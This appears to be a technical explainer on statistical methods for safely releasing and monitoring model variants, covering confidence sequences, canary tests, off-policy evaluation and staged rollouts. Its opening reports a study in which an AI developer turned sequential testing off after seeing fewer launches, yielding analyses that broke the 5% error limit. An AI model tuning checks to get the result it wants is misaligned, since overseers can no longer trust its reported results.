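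AI analysts can do the same. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), an AI acting as developer repeatedly revised the analysis of simulated experiments. It turned on sequential testing, then turned it off when a report showed far fewer launches. Some of its versions exceeded the 5% error limit, including those that checked results daily without sequential testing.

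The AI developer also wrote a rule that divides the error allowance among the looks. On each day from day 4 to day 13, a result needs a p-value (the chance of data at least this extreme if there were no real effect) below 0.0004, and on day 14 it needs one below 0.0414. The eleven allowances add up to 4.54%, so the total error for a single metric stays within 5%. This approach works when the operator knows the number of looks beforehand, but it leaves little chance of stopping early.

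### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence allows any number of looks. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference from an ordinary confidence interval in the position of "for all t". An ordinary upper bound satisfies

$$\text{for all } t:\quad \mathbb{P}(\mu \le U_t) \ge 1-\delta,$$

while an upper confidence sequence satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{for all } t:\ \mu \le U_t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

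An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of error each time the operator looks at the data. A 95% confidence sequence limits the chance of any error in the entire trial to 5%, so the operator can stop at any moment and for any reason.

The proof changes only one step of Hoeffding's. Think of M_t as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that costs will come out below their true mean. Hoeffding's fact implies that, whatever has happened so far, the gambler's expected wealth after the next bet is no higher than the current amount:

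$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{past}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. For one that starts at 1 and never goes negative, Ville's inequality states that

$$\mathbb{P}(M_t \ge 1/\delta \ \text{for some } t) \le \delta.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler leaves on reaching 20 units. No plan for when to leave can make this game profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than one in 20, the expected wealth would exceed that limit. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) thus describes Ville's inequality as extending Markov's from a single time to all times.

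The earlier bound with λ therefore holds at every t simultaneously, as long as the operator fixes λ at the start. Setting λ to 0.012 makes the bound equal to Hoeffding's at 166,000 requests, and the operator can also check the results at any other time. But the margin is 25 percentage points after 1,000 requests, and it never falls below 0.15 points.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, avoid this by dividing time into ever longer periods, using a value of λ suited to each, and sharing δ among the periods. For costs between 0 and 1, their formula gives

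$$U_t = \bar X_t + 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(5.2/\delta)}{t}}.$$

After 1,000 requests the margin is 6.2 points, compared with 3.9 under Hoeffding's bound. Certifying the variant from a measured rate of 1.2% would take about 479,000 requests, nearly three times as many as a single look would need.

Confidence sequences can use the variance too. In *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, Chugg and Ramdas (2025) derive one that is tighter than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's earlier formula once there are roughly 500 to 1,000 observations. When costs vary little around their mean, its large-sample width is nearly the best possible for this type of sequence. But rare harms produce very skewed data, and at a harm rate of 1.2% the sequence is about 2.6 times as wide as one that depended on the variance alone.

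Their sequence also allows the mean to change over time, but it then bounds only the average so far. If a variant has a harm rate of 1% for 27 days and 3% for the next three, its average is 1.2%, so a valid bound could be below the 1.5% threshold while current users face twice that rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring deployed models with change-point detection, which looks for abrupt shifts in properties such as safety or refusal behaviour.

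### Canary tests at Netflix and Meta

A canary test tries new software on a small group of users before full release. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues randomly assign some users to the new version and others to a copy of the existing one. One metric is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. They compare the full distribution of delays because a new version could lengthen the longest waits without changing the average, and users with slow connections already wait longest.

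The test draws a band around each version's distribution, wide enough to contain the true curve at all times with high probability. The release fails as soon as the bands separate in the harmful direction at any point. It passes when the data show that the new version is worse by at most a tolerance the developer chose. Without this second rule, a test of two equally good versions would usually run forever.

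In one canary test, the system detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, at a 1% error level. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the system detected the resulting drop in successful starts in 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier one-time tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. These speeds depend on Netflix's traffic. For a rarely used device, a test may last long enough for viewing habits to change, which would violate the test's assumption that the gaps between events follow a stable pattern.

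*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) avoids that assumption by recording only which version produced each harmful answer. Suppose the assistant's variant and baseline each get half of the trial traffic. If they are equally harmful, the next harmful answer is equally likely to come from either, at busy and quiet hours alike. The test takes the average probability of the record over a range of unequal splits of harmful answers and divides it by the probability under an equal split. If the two versions are equally harmful, this ratio is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the operator can raise an alarm when it reaches 1/δ with at most a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.

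If the variant's harm rate is 4% and the baseline's is 1%, four out of five harmful answers come from the variant. At a 5% error level, raising an alarm takes roughly 16 harmful answers, or about 640 requests. The operator needs somewhat more than that because they don't know the variant's true share of harmful answers in advance. Detecting a very bad variant therefore takes far less data than certifying a good one.

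Operators can also reduce the data they need by adjusting for differences that existed before the trial. Lindon, Ham and their co-authors needed half as many samples on average in Netflix tests when they adjusted for each device's earlier performance.

Meta checks every code and configuration change during its rollout. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that compare machines running the change with machines that are not. This comparison accounts for daily cycles and traffic spikes that would trip a fixed threshold. When a check fails, most systems automatically return to the previous version, and others pause and call an engineer.

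False alarms were a major problem because engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often, and some asked to delete them. Meta began measuring each check's accuracy and let engineers replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it. Over a year, the share of false positives fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failures and found that the reported rate was about half a percentage point too low. The lower rate does not show that the checks catch more faults, and KL and colleagues warn that a check too loose to ever fire catches nothing.

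Similar monitors can track a single conversation with a language model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares them on the share of safe conversations they wrongly flag and on how much of an unsafe conversation passes before they raise an alarm.

### Linear models and the confidence ellipsoid

The bounds so far need separate data on each policy. A learner choosing among many actions, such as a range of doses, can reuse data if it assumes a relation between an action's features and its cost. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, use a linear relation. They describe an action by a vector x of d features, and its observed cost is

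$$C = x^\top\theta + \text{noise},$$

where θ is an unknown vector of weights. In round t, the learner estimates θ by regularised least squares, which fits the past costs while penalising large weights:

$$\Sigma_t = \gamma I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = \Sigma_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} C_s x_s.$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, and Σ_t measures how much data the learner has in each direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the following ellipsoid in every round:

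$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top\Sigma_t(\theta-\hat\theta_t)} \le \beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = R\sqrt{d\ln\frac{1+(t-1)L^2/\gamma}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\gamma}\,S.$$

R limits the noise, L the length of any feature vector, and S the length of θ. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has tried often and long in those it has not. The pessimistic cost of an action is the highest cost that any θ in the ellipsoid would give it:

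$$x^\top\hat\theta_t + \beta_t\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}x}.$$

The learner may take the action only if this figure is at most τ. Pacchiano and colleagues refine this by assuming that the learner knows the exact cost of one safe action, so it has one fewer direction to estimate.

Suppose a drug's mean cost is proportional to its dose, the threshold is 0.8, R is 0.2, and the clinic knows that a full dose has a mean cost of at most 1.5. Half a dose is then safe from the start, because its mean cost is at most 0.75. After giving 100 patients half doses, the clinic estimates the mean cost of a full dose at 1.0. With γ at 0.01 and δ at 5%, the pessimistic cost of a full dose is 1.17, so the largest dose allowed is 0.8/1.17, or 0.68 of a full dose, compared with 0.80 if the clinic used the estimate alone.

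A learner can use half doses to learn about larger ones only because the model links them. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when arms have no features in common, pulling the safe arm gives no information about the others, so a learner cannot try a new arm and still guarantee that every round stays within the limit. Gaussian-process models link doses with a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

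The ellipsoid's guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

- **Noise bounds:** The noise averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. If R is too small, so is the safety margin.
- **Known parameter size:** The length of θ is at most S. If a full dose could cost 2 instead of 1.5, even the first half dose might be unsafe.
- **Correct features:** Cost really is linear in the features. Suppose it is instead twice the square of the dose. Half doses still cost 0.5 on average, so the estimate remains about 1.0, but the permitted dose of 0.68 costs about 0.92. More trials at half a dose would narrow the margin and permit even larger doses.
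- **Stable environment:** θ stays the same throughout.

The last assumption is especially doubtful when an operator introduces a new model because conditions have changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the comparison then happens while the data are still shifting, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new model. A control group helps account for changes that affect both versions equally, but it cannot show how either will perform next month.

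### "No violation detected" and "shown to be safe"

If a lower confidence bound on a variant's harm rate is above the threshold, the variant is unsafe. If an upper bound is below the threshold, the data show that the variant is safe, subject to δ and the assumptions. Otherwise, the data don't settle whether it is safe. The table compares exact one-sided 95% bounds with the 1.5% threshold, assuming the data are checked only once.

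| Harmful answers | Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 3.0% | Open |
| 12 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.9% | Open |
| 120 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% | Shown to be safe |
| 40 in 1,000 | 3.0% | 5.2% | Shown to be unsafe |

An alarm that goes off only when the lower bound crosses the threshold does not go off in any of the first three rows. A release system that approves every variant without an alarm therefore approves the one with 100 requests as well as the one with 10,000. The extreme case is a trial with no data. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) presents a canary system for robots and other safety-critical machines, and one of its software tests requires the system to promote, rather than roll back, a new version that received no traffic during its trial.

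Meta's system lets check authors specify how to handle missing data, and its quality reports flag checks without such a rule. Authors can also skip a check at stages where the sample is too small to support a conclusion. This prevents false alarms, but the stage then provides no evidence of safety on that metric. Netflix's second stopping rule is stricter and works like the non-inferiority margin in clinical trials.

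Some harm also appears only after a delay, as when a user follows bad advice and complains a week later. Analysts commonly count outcomes that have not yet arrived as zero. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) shows how to make this rigorous by bounding only the total that would have occurred by a given date under each version. The paper cautions against declaring a winner early, because the better version may depend on how long one waits. A variant that merely delays complaints would look safer than the baseline in the first week, even though the bound for that week would be correct.

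## Testing a policy on past data before release

The bounds from a live trial depend on requests the variant has already answered. Before the trial, the operator has only the baseline's logs. These logs can help if the baseline sometimes takes the actions the variant would take, because they then record how those actions turned out.

### Importance weighting

Write π₀(a|x) for the probability that the baseline takes action a on request x, π(a|x) for the new policy's probability, and c(x,a) for the expected cost of that action. The new policy's expected cost is

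$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,c(x,a).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a|x) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_0(a|x)\,\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\,c(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,c], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}.$$

The last expression is an average over the baseline's own actions, so the operator can estimate the new policy's cost by multiplying each logged cost by its importance weight w and averaging the results.

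Suppose the assistant can answer each request in detail or briefly. The baseline answers in detail 20% of the time, and a variant that users find more helpful would do so 80% of the time. The table shows the weights applied to a log of 10,000 requests.

| Answer | Baseline's probability | Variant's probability | Weight | Logged answers | Harmful | Harmful × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2,000 | 40 | 160 |
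| Brief | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 8,000 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | | | | 10,000 | 100 | 175 |

The baseline's harm rate is 1.0%, and the estimate for the variant is 1.75%, which is above the 1.5% threshold. No user has seen the variant. The estimate is less precise than one from a live trial of the same size, because most of it rests on the 2,000 detailed answers. Matching that precision takes about 3.7 times as many logged requests.

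Actions that are rare in the log make the estimate unstable. Suppose the baseline names a specific drug dose in one answer in 1,000, and a variant would do so in half of its answers. Each logged dose answer then has a weight of 500, and 10,000 requests contain about ten of them. If 2% of dose answers are harmful, they should add 1 percentage point to the variant's estimated harm rate. But there is an 82% chance that the log contains no harmful dose answers and the estimate rises by nothing, while a single harmful one would raise it by 5 points.

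If the baseline never names a dose, the log has no information about answers that do, and the weighted average leaves them out. This underestimates any reward that cannot be negative, which is a safe mistake, but it also underestimates the share of harmful answers, which makes the new policy look safer than it is. The operator can avoid this by estimating the share of harmless answers and subtracting it from 1, so that anything missing from the log counts as harmful. In the example with detailed and brief answers, this makes the estimate about six times less precise.

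Weights can grow quickly over sequences of actions, because the weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights at each step. The baseline gives ten detailed answers in a row in about one in 10 million conversations, while the variant does so in about 11% of conversations. Such a conversation would have a weight of about a million, and the log probably contains none.

### High-confidence policy improvement

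Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a procedure for approving new policies from these estimates. The user sets the lowest acceptable performance and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It puts one fifth of the logs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches the training set for a single candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
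3. It uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. If the bound meets the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

With little data, the search in step 2 tends to find policies that look good on the training set but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate with the baseline. If the mix is half and half, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time can only be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a policy to part of the training set and checks it on the rest.

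For step 3, they compared three kinds of bound. The strictest, which the same researchers presented in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), limits the influence of very large weighted returns. It makes no false assumptions but needs the most data. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data 2,000 times. Either can have an error rate above δ. On simulated data with a heavy tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, the strict bound had no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap's error rate was about 5%, the rate permitted.

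In a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the algorithm found a better policy from 900 recorded episodes with the strict bound, or 400 when mixing was added. With the bootstrap, it needed as few as 50. The algorithm approved a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time on this task, and never on a small grid puzzle or an advertising task built from a large company's data.

An operator will want to repeat the procedure as new logs arrive, which raises the error rate, as repeated looks at a live trial do. The original paper bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds at 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, which is 50% for ten rounds at 5% each. The corrected bound requires discarding the test data after each approval. Thomas and colleagues recommend keeping the data, because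 larger test sets allow tighter bounds. Their proof does not cover keeping the data once the policy has changed, because the old test data have influenced which candidates the algorithm proposes.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar rule for a driving policy. The learner adopts a candidate only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This rule ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. If the estimate is too low by chance, a slightly worse candidate can pass. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to the 2015 algorithm in *CSPI-MT*, and instead bound the difference in performance between the two policies.

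### The Seldonian template

The 2015 procedure protects only against a drop in the quantity that the algorithm maximises. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended it to any harm the user can measure. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let D be the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of harm that is positive when the policy is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

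$$\mathbb{P}\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For the assistant, g would be the harm rate minus 1.5%. The algorithm again splits the data. It uses one part to choose a candidate and the other to test g, then returns either the candidate or no solution. With several constraints, the candidate must pass a test for each. The user must be able to recognise harm in a record, but need not know beforehand which policies cause it.

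Thomas, da Silva and their co-authors tested the template on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal, and g measured whether a new policy would make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm, which only penalised low blood sugar as part of its objective, often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The researchers present this as a proof of principle and do not intend either algorithm for direct use in patients.

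The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy across all runs, including those that return no policy. The share of unsafe policies among those it approves can be much higher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed variants are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, while the 100 safe ones each have a 50% chance. About 45 unsafe and 50 safe variants pass, so nearly half of the approved variants are unsafe. An operator can lower this share by using a smaller δ, collecting more test data, or proposing fewer unsafe variants.

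### The winner's curse

The 2015 and Seldonian procedures test only one candidate because testing many and keeping the best makes the winner look safer than it is. Suppose 20 variants each have a true harm rate of 2%, and the operator measures each on 1,000 requests. The variant with the fewest harmful answers will typically have about 12, or 1.2%. Each measurement is unbiased, but choosing the lowest of the 20 favors variants whose measured rate fell below their true rate by chance. This is the winner's curse, which Prinster and colleagues call the "optimizer's curse".

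Testing each candidate for safety does not remove the problem. The chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes grows with the number tested, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of user groups checked. If 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes about 64% of the time. Candidates tested on the same log usually have correlated results, which tends to lower this figure, but it can still be far above 5%.

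Searching past data for a policy can make the curse worse, because rare actions have the noisiest estimates. In the drug-dose example, about four in five logs contain no harmful dose answer. An algorithm that searches such a log for a helpful policy with a low measured harm rate tends to favour dose answers.

Cho and colleagues simulated a case in which the baseline was the best policy available. Choosing the alternative with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

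### Ways to test several candidates

Testing a single candidate policy avoids the winner's curse, but the operator must then choose that candidate using a small training set. If the candidate fails the test, the operator keeps the baseline, even though another candidate might have passed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the failure probability among the candidates. With 20 candidates and a total δ of 5%, each must pass at the 0.25% level. The chance of any error is then at most 5%, even if the results are correlated. Under the normal approximation, each test needs about 2.9 times as much data as a test at the 5% level for the same margin of error.

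*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) reduces this drawback when the operator can guess which candidates are safest. In fixed-order testing, the operator lists the candidates from safest to riskiest before seeing the test data, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies this to recommendations, starting with small sets and enlarging them until a test fails.

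*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proves that no correction is necessary, because only the first unsafe candidate matters. Suppose the assistant's operator tests variants that give detailed answers 25%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of the time, and that the true harm rate exceeds 1.5% once this share passes 60%. The first unsafe variant is then the one at 65%. The procedure can approve an unsafe variant only if this one passes, which has at most a 5% chance. Later tests cannot raise that chance, because the procedure reaches them only if the 65% variant has already passed.

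The guarantee holds for any order that the operator fixes without using the test data, but a poor order can stop the procedure before it reaches safe candidates. If the 30% variant fails by bad luck, the procedure never tests the 35% variant, even if it is safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points that share the failure probability, so five starting points would use 1% each. They found that fixed-order testing certified candidates much more readily than Bonferroni. With either method, the operator may choose any approved candidate, even by comparing rewards on the same test data, because the guarantee covers the whole approved set.

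Cho and colleagues' method, CSPI-MT, applies to policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. It uses the training data, one fifth of the total, to choose which cutoffs to test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then considers others with higher estimated gains. It adds one only if, after correcting for the extra test, every selected cutoff still looks likely to pass. It then tests the selected cutoffs together on the remaining data and chooses the one with the highest estimated gain among those that pass.

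The correction accounts for how closely the results are related. If the score is a person's age, cutoffs at 40 and 41 select nearly the same people for treatment, so their estimates rise and fall together. Testing both adds little to the chance of an error, but Bonferroni would still adjust for two separate tests.

Cho and colleagues compared their method, CSPI-MT, with the 2015 algorithm on simulated data and on data from 33,797 unemployed people in a French experiment on job counselling. At a 5% error level, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm on two simulated datasets and 50% more often on the French data. A version of CSPI-MT that tests only one cutoff achieved similar gains over the 2015 algorithm, so much of the benefit comes from a more precise estimator, which uses predicted outcomes to reduce noise. The strict version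 of the 2015 algorithm found no improvements, but Cho and colleagues had replaced its original bound, which was designed for large weights, with Hoeffding's bound.

The guarantee for CSPI-MT holds only as the sample grows without limit, although error rates stayed below the chosen level in the simulation where the baseline was best. The guarantee also requires that the logged choices depend only on recorded information and that treating one person does not affect another's outcome.

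### Conformal Policy Control

All these procedures approve or reject policies that someone has already proposed. If the assistant's variant with 80% detailed answers fails, the operator returns to the baseline's 20%, even though something in between may be safe. Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, searches for such an intermediate policy. It does so by limiting the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the baseline's with a cap β:

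$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a|x) \propto \min\left(\pi(a|x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a|x)\right).$$

The symbol ∝ means the method rescales the results to add up to 1. With a cap of 1.5, the value for a detailed answer is the smaller of 0.8 and 1.5 × 0.2, which is 0.3. The value for a brief answer is the smaller of 0.2 and 1.5 × 0.8, which is 0.2. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives deployed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The assistant therefore gives detailed answers three times as often as the baseline, which exceeds the cap of 1.5 because the method rescales after applying the cap.

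In the example, 2% of detailed answers and 0.75% of brief answers are harmful. Raising the cap moves the assistant from the baseline to the variant:

| Cap β | Detailed answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% (baseline) | 1.00% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 1.25% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.50% |
| 4 | 80% (variant) | 1.75% |

A language model has too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, but the operator can avoid that calculation. The variant drafts an answer, and the system keeps it with probability βπ₀/π, or always if that ratio exceeds 1. At a cap of 1.5, the system keeps every brief draft and 37.5% of detailed ones. Each reply then takes two drafts on average, so one drawback of this safety measure is extra computation.

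#### Choosing the cap

The operator doesn't know the harm rates in the table and must choose the cap from the baseline's logs. The method starts with a very low cap, where the policy is almost the same as the baseline, and raises it step by step. At each step it checks whether

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,c_i + \tilde w_{\max}\,B \le \tau.$$

Here c_i is the cost in record i, and w̃_i is that record's importance weight under the capped policy. B is the highest possible cost, and w̃_max is the largest weight the next case could have. The method scales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The last term on the left is the next case's contribution if it goes as badly as possible. The search stops at the first cap that fails and uses the one before it.

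If the logged harm rates match the true ones, the rule allows detailed answers 43% of the time with 1,000 records and 58% with 10,000, close to the 60% that the operator could allow with perfect knowledge. Searching upwards from the safe end matters because harm may rise and fall as the cap increases. A search for the highest cap that looks safe could skip over lower caps that look unsafe and choose one whose estimate is low by luck.

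#### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the next action satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau + \max(\tau, B-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record in the data replaces another. If the choice depends heavily on a few records, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. With a maximum cost of 1 and a threshold of 1.5%, an ε of 1% raises the bound to about 2.5%. The clipping rule helps because a 10% increase in the cap changes the probability of any action by at most 10%, but the theorem does not give a value for ε. The theorem requires the baseline to be safe and each policy to give some probability to every action the others might take.

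Conformal Policy Control guarantees that the harm rate meets the target on average over the data used to choose the cap. If half of all possible logs led to a policy with a 1.2% harm rate and the other half to one with 1.8%, the average would be 1.5% and the method would meet its target. A Seldonian algorithm with δ set to 5% could return the 1.8% policy at most 5% of the time. Because Conformal Policy Control only has to meet the target on average, it doesn't need a wide safety margin for error in the estimate and can allow 58% detailed answers after only 10,000 records. The Seldonian guarantee is more useful for an operator who releases one policy to everyone, because users of a policy with a 1.8% harm rate don't benefit from the lower rate that a different log would have produced.

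The proof also uses exact weights, which are hard to compute once the data come from several rounds of changing policies. Each weight then requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, and even 20 records can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. If the sample misses an action with a much larger weight, the allowance for the next case is too small. The theorem does not cover these approximations, so the evidence for the practical version comes from experiments.

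#### The experiments

The first experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related rule that adjusts a filter on claims instead of the policy. The filter removed claims with low confidence scores from answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including Learn then Test. Prinster and colleagues attribute the difference from Learn then Test to that method's stricter, high-probability guarantee.

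They then used Conformal Policy Control to choose training examples for models of robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. They used an artificial rule to label some examples infeasible, and allowed the learner to choose these at most 20% of the time. The method kept to this limit on all three datasets while reducing prediction error. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit.

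The hardest test was sequence design, a stand-in for designing biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial test function scored them and marked some as infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method kept this share under control while the scores continued to improve. With limits above 60%, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

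These limits are far looser than the assistant's 1.5%. A designer may accept a 60% failure rate because an infeasible sequence only wastes a trial, but nobody would accept that rate for harmful answers to users. A low threshold also makes the method harder to use, because harmful records are rarer and each has more influence on the cap.

The guarantee is also an average over contexts, so it can hold even when one group of requests has a high harm rate. It also depends on the mix of requests staying the same, because importance weights correct for changes in how the assistant answers, not in what users ask. If a riskier kind of request became twice as common next month, the log would still reflect the old proportion, and the chosen cap could be too high. Prinster and colleagues note that the operator may then need to recalibrate, which requires data on the new mix of requests.

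## Deciding how much traffic a variant receives

Past data can show that a variant deserves a live trial, but the operator still has to choose how many users receive the variant. Most large digital services use a staged rollout, in which the variant starts with a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, and the operator raises the share in steps as long as the results are acceptable.

### What a small share protects against

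Suppose the assistant's operator compares the variant with an equally large baseline group. If the variant's harm rate is 4%, Lindon and Malek's test raises an alarm after roughly 640 requests, half of them answered by the variant. That number doesn't depend on the variant's share of traffic, so a smaller share delays the alarm without reducing the harm that comes before it.

| Variant's share | Time until the alarm | Extra harmful answers before the alarm | Extra harmful answers per day of delay after it |
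|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 hours | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 46 minutes | 10 | 300 |
| 50% | 9 minutes | 10 | 1,500 |

Giving a variant a small share of traffic helps mainly when faults take a long time to catch or fix, for instance because reviewers need a day to judge the answers or engineers need a day to withdraw the variant. It also limits the damage from faults that no metric covers.

The drawback of a small share is that a trial may run for weeks without a conclusive result. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, give an example from LinkedIn, where a new feature lowers revenue by 1%. Two weeks at a 10% share cost 14 × 10% × 1%, or 1.4% of a day's revenue, and the trial is still too imprecise to detect the loss. Two days at 50% cost 1.0% of a day's revenue and do detect it.

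This result depends on the same users coming back. The variance of a comparison between two groups is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the variant's share, so precision is greatest at 50%. But if every day brought new users, two weeks at 10% would give about 2.5 times as much information as two days at 50%. At LinkedIn, precision hardly improves after the first week, presumably because most of the second week's visitors have already taken part. An operator whose requests are independent has less to gain from a short trial at a large share.

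### How SQR measures risk

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year when it built SQR (speed, quality and risk). An average experiment went through four traffic steps of about six days each, and teams waited almost as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%. Under SQR, the steps below 50% are for limiting risk, so an experiment should leave them as soon as the risk is tolerable. The 50% step is for measuring the effect and lasts at least a week.

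SQR defines the risk of moving to a traffic share q as

$$R(q) = |e| \cdot \max(r, r_0) \cdot \max(q, q_0).$$

Here e is the relative change in a metric among the users whom the feature affects, and r is the trigger rate, the fraction of traffic that the feature affects. The experiment may move to share q if R(q) is at most a tolerance τ. The owners of each metric set its tolerance to the most damage to the metric's overall level that they would accept for a day. Suppose a feature changes a metric by 4% among the users it affects, half of all traffic triggers it, and the tolerance is 0.2%. At a 10% share the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2%, so 10% is the largest share allowed.

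The floors r₀ and q₀ keep a severe effect that reaches few people from looking harmless. For example, without floors, a feature that cuts a metric by 60% for 1% of traffic would have a risk of 0.006% at a 1% share, far below the tolerance. If both floors were 10%, the risk would be 0.6%, and it would exceed the tolerance at any share. Xu and colleagues do not publish the floors LinkedIn uses.

Above the floors, the formula limits average harm across the whole service. Suppose the assistant's operator tolerates a 50% relative increase in the harm rate, from 1.0% to 1.5%. The 4% variant could then receive 10% of traffic, because the overall rate would be 1.3%. But the users in that 10% would face a rate of 4%. An operator who wants to protect each of them also needs a limit on the variant's own harm rate.

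The formula uses only the size of the effect, not its direction, because some increases in a metric turn out to be bad. A feature that raises a metric can therefore look as risky as one that lowers it.

### The sequential test

The true effect e is unknown, so SQR tests whether the risk at the next share is tolerable. Each day it compares how well the data fit the two possibilities:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\pi_0 \cdot \max_{R(q) \le \tau} f(\text{data})}{\pi_1 \cdot \max_{R(q) > \tau} f(\text{data})}.$$

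The likelihood f measures how well a given effect fits the data. The numerator uses the best-fitting tolerable effect, and the denominator uses the best-fitting intolerable one. The weights π₀ and π₁ are the experimenter's prior probabilities that the risk is tolerable and intolerable, respectively.

LinkedIn sets two error limits, 0.2 for approving a share of traffic that is too risky and 0.01 for rejecting one that is tolerable. With these limits, the experiment moves up to a larger share if the odds that it is tolerable are at least 5 to 1, and stops if they are 100 to 1 against. If the odds fall between these thresholds, the experiment keeps its current share for another day. The system considers shares of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and moves to the largest that passes.

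These settings favour speed, which Xu and colleagues justify by LinkedIn's ability to identify bad experiments quickly through other means. Where a variant could give harmful answers, an operator would probably want the opposite settings, accepting more unnecessary stops in exchange for fewer unsafe increases in traffic.

The prior can also largely determine whether a variant's share of traffic increases. If an experimenter describes a change as low risk and the system sets π₀ to 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, already above the required 5 to 1. The share then rises at the first check unless the data point towards excessive risk.

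### Moving up after seven undecided days

If the test has reached no decision by day seven, SQR assumes there is no effect to detect and recommends moving up. This treats an inconclusive test as evidence of safety, and it undermines the 0.2 error limit, which covers only the approvals that the test itself makes. A variant slightly above the tolerance usually gets no decision all week and then moves up by default.

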